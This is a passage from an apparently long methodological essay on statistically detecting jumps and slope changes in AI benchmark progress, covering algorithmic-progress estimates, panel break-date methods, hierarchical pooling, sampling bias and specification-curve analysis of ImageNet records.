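Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using variation in compute that is unrelated to algorithm quality. If neither is possible, an analyst can estimate c from systems that share one training recipe and differ only in size, then apply that value to the record.

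### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress can't be observed directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the part of the improvement that compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth. Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance fixed instead of using a regression. They found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Chips improved about 11-fold over the same period at the pace of Moore's law.

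Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an adjusted equation to published ImageNet results. The core of it is an index of effective compute:

α₁ + 0.159·(year − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

The predicted share of photographs that a network labels correctly on its first guess is the logistic function of this index times the logistic function of a similar index for training data. The two slopes are almost equal, so a year of better algorithms has about the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8. The compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months on average across resamples of the data, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

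That is little evidence about 2012, because the equation starts with AlexNet and assumes a single steady rate of progress from then on. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data are too poor to show whether the pace was constant even within the period they cover.

The estimate suggests a test. If algorithms had already been improving at that pace before 2012, the methods of 2010 would have needed about six times AlexNet's compute to match it, with a range of two to 64 times for the interval of 4 to 25 months. Somebody could train the 2010 winner's system with that much compute and see how close it gets to an error of 16.4%. If it fell far short, the break would remain at constant compute.

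Measuring algorithmic progress at a fixed level of performance makes progress look faster when the level is higher, because an old method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a modern score, or may never reach it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months at an accuracy of 60% and every 0.67 months at 88%.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tested for a break in language model progress after adjusting for scale. They fitted a similar equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using at most three per paper in the main analysis, and found that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months. They then let the rate change at the start of a given year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. This is only a weak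 hint of a slope change, because the five comparisons overlap and so aren't independent evidence, few of the models are from before 2017, and Ho and colleagues call the test under-powered.

Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2017, is closer to a jump. Switching to it improved performance by as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would have (interval 3.3 to 46), which is equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. They add that this estimate may be too low if the transformer was also a "convenient vehicle" for using more compute, which is the mediator objection again.

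Whitfill doubts the overall rate of progress estimated by Ho and colleagues. Their fit gives a data exponent of 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The rate is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so the estimate could be nine times too high. The factor of nine is a first-pass figure, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models.

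Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) make a deeper criticism in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the innovations of those years from small language models one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total under 100-fold.

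They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, which both matter more at large scale, account for 88% of that gain on a log scale. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the tested range, and the exact multiples are sensitive to the slope for LSTMs.

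The finding means that a change in compute growth can look like a break in algorithmic progress. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If compute rises 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the 63% implies that efficiency grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute only doubled each year, the same algorithms would show gains of 27% a year. The "algorithmic" trend would then bend even if researchers were producing as many new ideas as before, and adjusting for compute with a single coefficient would not remove the bend.

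*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the return to compute from families of models with one training recipe, as capability = k·ln(compute) + b. Here b stands for algorithmic quality, and the yearly saving in compute is exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. Because k sits in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it matter enormously:

| Model family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed |
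|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

The central estimate is sixfold a year, and the intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50.

Yet the same figures make it fairly clear that training compute does not explain the speed-up of April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. Compute can explain a change in slope only if its own growth rate changed. With the average k of 0.168, growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold a year to about 37-fold to produce the whole speed-up, and the three values of k give a range of 27-fold to 83-fold. Training compute for leading language models has instead grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The speed-up, if it was real, therefore remains after the adjustment. The adjustment leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models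 use while answering, which may well be part of the explanation.

### Measuring research effort

Research effort is harder to measure than compute. Analysts can measure it by the number of entrants, authors or papers, or by spending. Entrants are easy to count but include only people who chose to compete. Counting authors gives a student's summer project the same weight as a five-year programme, and paper counts depend on publishing habits. Spending is the broadest measure, but much of it pays for compute, so an equation that includes both spending and compute partly counts compute twice.

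Economists often divide the rate of progress by the number of researchers and call the result research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, did this for several industries and found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The transistor count followed a straight line on a log scale, but progress per researcher fell steeply. Tamay Besiroglu applied the same approach to machine learning and also found declining productivity.

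For ImageNet, the number of classification teams gives a crude version of this ratio.

| Year | Teams | Fall in log error | Fall per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2012 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 2013 | 18 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 2014 | over 20 | 0.57 | under 0.03 |

The record looked most like a slope change in log error, but progress per team looks like a jump, with one exceptional year followed by a return to about the old rate. The faster progress in 2013 and 2014 coincided with more than four times as many teams as in 2011.

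This result is fragile. The 2011 figure depends on a year when only four teams took part. Eleven had entered in 2010, and if their work also contributed to the 2011 result, the old rate per team was nearer 0.01 and a modest bend remains. Dividing by the number of teams also assumes that twice as many teams make twice as much progress. When 18 teams are trying variants of one network, much of their work overlaps, so adjusting by the logarithm of effort is more realistic and would remove less of the bend. A larger field also raises the best score through luck alone.

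The mediator objection also applies to research effort, because one way a new method speeds up a field is by attracting more researchers, as AlexNet presumably did.

A simple count of Go programs would record AlphaGo as one more entrant, even though DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project and some competing programs had one or two. Scientific American saw no genuinely new insight in AlphaGo's algorithms and credited, among other things, superb software engineering. On that view, the jump in Go strength came largely from greater effort.

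## Combining many short records

Every adjustment adds a coefficient, and seven ImageNet winners are too few to estimate many. Other benchmarks can supply more data. Economists call a set of series covering the same period a *panel*, and they use panels to find breaks that can't be detected in any single series. Panel methods leave each benchmark on its own scale and combine only the evidence about the break, whereas stitching, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merges the benchmarks into one record.

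### One break date for many records

Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, works out the simplest case, in which each series has a constant level that changes at the same unknown date. The changes can differ in size and direction, and some series need not change. For each candidate date, the analyst fits one level before the date and another after it to every series, then adds up the squared residuals across the panel. The estimate is the date with the smallest total.

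In Bai's simulations with ten time points, one series gives a poor estimate of the date of the change, while 100 series give the right date every time. They do so even when the new level lasts for only one time point, which a single series could never distinguish from a fluke. In longer simulations with small changes, using ten series instead of one reduced the typical width of a nominal 90% interval from 25 periods to five and raised the share of intervals containing the true date from 64% to 90%.

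Averaging the dates estimated separately from each series works less well, because a series without a break can return any date. Bai's method has the same weakness if no series in the panel changed, since it assumes that a break exists and only estimates its date. To test whether a particular series changed, Bai suggests estimating the break date from all the other series and then running a Chow test on that series at that date. The ordinary threshold applies because the tested series played no part in choosing the date. For example, an analyst could date the arrival of deep learning from nine other benchmarks and test ImageNet at that date.

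AI records have trends, which Bai's basic model doesn't include. Casini and Perron describe a 2011 extension by Kim that covers breaks in a trend. But if strong common causes move all the series together, adding more series doesn't make the estimated break date converge any faster than it would with one. The left-out series also isn't independent of the others, so using them to date the break no longer protects the Chow test.

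*Common breaks in means for cross-correlated fixed-T panel data* (Westerlund, 2019) first removes the movements common to the series, then applies an estimator designed for independent series. If deep learning lowered the error on every AI benchmark by a similar amount in the same year, that drop would be a common movement, and the analyst might remove the break along with the noise.

### What ten records are worth

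Suppose each of N records gives an estimate of its jump with standard error s, and the errors have a correlation of ρ between any two records. The average of the N estimates has variance

s²·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

If the records' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), combining ten records cuts the standard error from s to s/√10, or about a third of its single-record value. With any positive ρ, the variance can't fall below ρs² however many records the analyst adds. A panel of N records is as precise as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent records.

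A single record of ten annual results, with the break in the middle and a known scatter σ, can reveal a jump of about 3.5σ with 80% power. Ten such records do better by an amount that depends almost entirely on ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Independent records that ten are worth | Detectable average jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.1σ |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.1σ |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8σ |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.3σ |

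Results on different AI benchmarks depend on the same chips, the same few laboratories and often the same idea. The Toronto group's three networks of June 2012 all used dropout, so good results from all three would have been closer to one independent piece of evidence than to three.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an average correlation of 0.82 between language models' scores on different benchmarks. At that value, ten benchmarks would count as only 1.2 independent ones. But 0.82 is too high for this purpose, because it includes the improvement over time that the benchmarks share, while the formula uses the correlation of errors around each trend. Correlations within shorter periods, which remove some of the trend, average 0.90 for eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 0.43 for four models from September 2024 on. Even at 0.43, ten benchmarks would count as only two independent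 ones, though four models are hardly enough to estimate a correlation.

### A separate jump and bend for each benchmark

There is little reason to expect deep learning to have helped image recognition and chess equally. A *hierarchical model* gives benchmark k its own jump d_k and bend g_k, and treats them as draws from distributions that all benchmarks share:

d_k ~ Normal(D, ω²) and g_k ~ Normal(G, ψ²)

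D and G are the average jump and bend, and ω and ψ measure how much the true values vary between benchmarks. The model pulls each benchmark's own estimate towards the average. The estimate has a weight of ω²/(ω² + s_k²), where s_k is its standard error, and the average has the remaining weight.

The estimated jump for the ImageNet winners is 0.34 in log error, with a standard error of about 0.31. Suppose the average jump over other benchmarks were 0.10, and the true jumps varied across benchmarks with a standard deviation of ω = 0.2. ImageNet's own estimate would get a weight of 0.29, and its estimated jump would shrink to 0.17. Combining ten independent contests as short as ImageNet's would give the average jump a standard error of about 0.12, which is small enough to detect an average of 0.33 with 80% power. With only one contest, the jump would have to be almost 0.9 to be detected with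 the same power.

The weak point is ω, which the analyst must estimate from the same few records. Korevaar, Turner and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of pooling in *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series*, using 3, 5 or 20 series, some with only 12 points. They fitted a jump and a slope change to each series, then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to precise ones. The averages were unbiased, but short series gave standard errors that were too small, so chance differences between series looked real. When the true effects were identical, analyses using ordinary least squares still showed a spread between series in 57% of panels with three series and 89% of those with twenty.

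Even so, it is safer to let the effect vary between series than to assume it is the same in all of them. With 12-point series, assuming one common effect gave intervals that were too narrow, and a more elaborate method for handling correlated errors made them narrower still. Letting the effect vary mostly fixed this. The method used to analyse each series matters in real data too. *Comparison of statistical methods used to meta-analyse results from interrupted time series*, which covers 282 series, found important differences in the pooled standard errors between methods.

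Korevaar and colleagues pool jumps and slope changes separately because the two estimates were practically uncorrelated in 473 real series. But in a record shaped like ImageNet's, with two results before the break and five after it, the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of about 0.8, so the analyst should pool jumps and slope changes jointly.

Some benchmarks may have had no break, and a normal distribution of jumps describes such a mix poorly. *Estimating mono- and bi-phasic regression parameters* allows for this in a medical model, which assumes that each patient's data follow either one line or two and estimates which. Applied to benchmarks, such a model would estimate the share of records that broke, which may be more interesting than the average jump.

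Combining records can also help estimate ordinary progress. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) models 25 technologies as flat stretches interrupted by steps, much like a running best. Each technology has its own typical step size and waiting time, drawn from distributions common to all of them. The model predicted the last five years of data better than smooth growth curves did. It contains no breaks, so it treats a large step as a large draw from the usual distribution of steps. ImageNet had recorded only one step before 2012, so a model of this kind would estimate its normal step size almost entirely from other benchmarks.

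Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pool forecast errors instead. They treat 53 technologies as random walks with drift on a log scale and find that the errors, once rescaled, follow one distribution. Pooling could provide an estimate of how much yearly gains normally vary, which two results can't provide. AlexNet reduced log error by 0.36 more than the previous year's winner did. If yearly gains have a standard deviation of v, the difference between two gains has a standard deviation of v√2, so 0.36 is more than two standard deviations only if v is below 0.13. The gains of the four winners after AlexNet varied by about 0.2, which would make AlexNet's gain fairly ordinary, but contests from before 2012 would give a more suitable value of v.

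### Lining records up by method

Neural networks reached speech recognition around 2011, ImageNet in 2012 and Go in 2015. Because the years differ, averaging the records by calendar year can make a sudden break look gradual. One possible fix is to count years from when a neural network took each record, and then average.

This is circular, because a method wins only in a year when it does well. Suppose older methods improve by exactly 2 points a year, and a new method follows the same trend on average, but its results vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the year when the new method first wins, its result is on average 2.4 points above the trend. Ten aligned records would therefore show a jump of 2.4 points with a standard error of about 0.6, even though the new method is no better on average, and adding more records would shrink the standard error without removing the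 false jump.

Aligning records on the year a method was first *entered* avoids most of the problem. The ImageNet date stays the same, since nobody had entered a deep network before AlexNet, but dates elsewhere change a great deal. Convolutional networks were already among the best programs on handwritten digits in 1998, and a chess engine based on deep learning appeared in 2015 with a rating typical of the late 1990s. However, a first entry can come long before the method performs well, which would hide a real break. Bai's approach of dating each break from the other series is better when the series really do share a break date. Another check is to align the same records on years when one older method replaced another, and measure the resulting jump.

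### Verdicts by field in 2017

Sarah Constantin, who blogs as srconstantin, compared fields in 2017 by looking at graphs of their records.

| Field | Constantin's verdict on deep learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | discontinuity | ImageNet errors in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | discontinuity | error rates in 2011 |
| Strategy games | no clear discontinuity | gains roughly followed hardware and data |
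| Language tasks | no clear discontinuity | neural networks were no better than the existing trend |
| Translation | ambiguous | automatic scores and human judges disagreed |
| Arcade games | ambiguous | no earlier programs to compare |

These are judgements by eye, without a test or a common scale, and after looking at log error, Constantin later withdrew a claim that image recognition was slowing. Some of the comparisons are still informative. The visible jump in question answering came around 2006, and the neural networks introduced in 2014 were not much better than the best program of 2013. The leading method for identifying paraphrases in 2017 wasn't a neural network.

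Constantin's 2017 verdicts on language and translation are out of date, at least as a guide to what neural networks could do, since neural networks now dominate both. Ott and colleagues see a slight cluster of unusually large gains on language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, just after Constantin wrote. This suggests that deep learning's effect on language came later, so the verdict on language could still have been right for its time. The chess verdict has held up better on one measure, because AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the Swedish rating list between 1984 and 2018.

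Counting how many records test positive for a jump is also a poor way to combine them. If ten fields had each had a jump the size of AlexNet's, in records as short as ImageNet's, a test that allows the slope to change would miss about seven of the jumps. Pooling the estimated jump sizes would keep the information that is lost when each record is reduced to a yes or no.

### How benchmarks get into the sample

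Pooling records can't correct bias in how they were chosen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress in 20 of 38 technological trends. In 12 of those 20, the jump was worth at least a century and clearly departed from the trend. But AI Impacts had looked for such cases by collecting about ninety suggestions, partly through a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs, so it calls the frequency it found at most a loose upper bound for similar trends.

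AI Impacts' rules for trends also favor jumps over slope changes. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only at the third point, so it can first count a sharp bend as one or two jumps. This matters less for finding unusual events than for telling jumps from slope changes.

For contrast, *A prior for technological discontinuities* examines 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. It classes 12 of them (24%) as having a big discontinuity, and guesses that about four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, compared with 32% in AI Impacts' sample. The list is a better sample, but the classification rests on one person's reading, mostly of Wikipedia articles. The true size of the gap between the samples is therefore uncertain, though its direction is as expected.

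Similarly, people remember ImageNet because deep learning won it, so a panel of remembered contests from around 2012 would overstate the typical jump.

Abandoned benchmarks create the opposite bias. When older methods stop improving on a test, researchers lose interest, and nobody may run the new method on it when it arrives. The record then ends in a flat line, exactly where a jump would have stood out most. Ott and colleagues' survey of record shapes also left out benchmarks with too few entries. (Some tests disappear because older methods had nearly solved them, and those had little room for a jump, so the overall bias could go either way.)

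Few records have enough earlier results to be useful. The number of benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data began to rise only in 2013, too late to show what AlexNet changed. Someone could now run an early deep network on abandoned tests that still exist, as the Swedish chess testers ran a new program on their old machine.

### Running every defensible analysis

Even with a fixed list of benchmarks, an analyst has to choose a frontier, a scale, a first year and a break model. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, point out that such choices turn one set of raw data into many data sets, each with its own result, and propose analysing all of them. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, observe that the choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. The choice between log error and its reciprocal fits this description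 fairly well.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, turn the idea into three steps. The analyst first lists every combination of choices that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. The analyst then plots all the estimates in order of size, marking the choices behind each, and finally tests whether the estimates, taken together, would be surprising if there were no effect.

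Their example is the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable analyses, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant in that direction. Either side of the dispute could have published a reasonable analysis supporting its view.

A small grid for ImageNet has two frontiers (winners to 2016 and runners-up to 2014), three scales, two first years and three break models, with the break fixed at 2012. That makes 36 cells. Six are impossible: with a 2011 start there is only one earlier result, so a model with both a jump and a bend can't estimate the old slope. Another six are duplicates, because with one earlier result a jump alone and a bend alone give identical fits. The remaining 24 have these p-values against a straight line:

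| Record | Scale | Jump, from 2010 | Bend, from 2010 | Both, from 2010 | Jump or bend, from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | raw error | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Winners | log error | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Winners | reciprocal | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Runners-up | raw error | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Runners-up | log error | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Runners-up | reciprocal | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

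Four of the 24 cells pass the 5% threshold. Three are bends on the log or reciprocal scale and one is a jump in raw error. None of the four passes without the 2010 result. The median p-value is about 0.18, which is lower than expected by chance, but the cells reuse the same few results, so they are not 24 independent pieces of evidence. They also should not all be weighted equally, because the runners-up have only five results. With five results, a model with both terms leaves one degree of freedom, so its F would have to reach about 200 to pass.

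The joint test is harder here than for hurricanes. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the storms, rerun all 1,728 analyses and repeat this many times. Shuffling the years of a record would destroy its trend, so an analyst would have to simulate records without a break and run the whole grid on each. But a straight line in raw error is a curve in log error, so "no break" means different things in different rows. The analyst should therefore repeat the simulation with a straight trend on each of the three scales and report all the results.

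Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole curve in advance. For AI records, the analyst should settle the following before seeing any scores:

- which benchmarks to include, by a rule about dates and numbers of entries, and what to do with abandoned ones;
- which frontiers and scales are defensible, and where each record starts and ends;
- how to choose the break date, such as the first entry of a new method;
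- whether the claim concerns a jump, a bend or either, and how large it must be to matter;
- how to weight the records and allow for their shared causes.

A rule requiring three results before the break would exclude ImageNet. That may be a reason to loosen the rule, but only someone who hadn't seen the winning error rates could make that choice impartially. The grid's break date of 2012 was also chosen with the results known, so its four low p-values are weaker evidence than they look.
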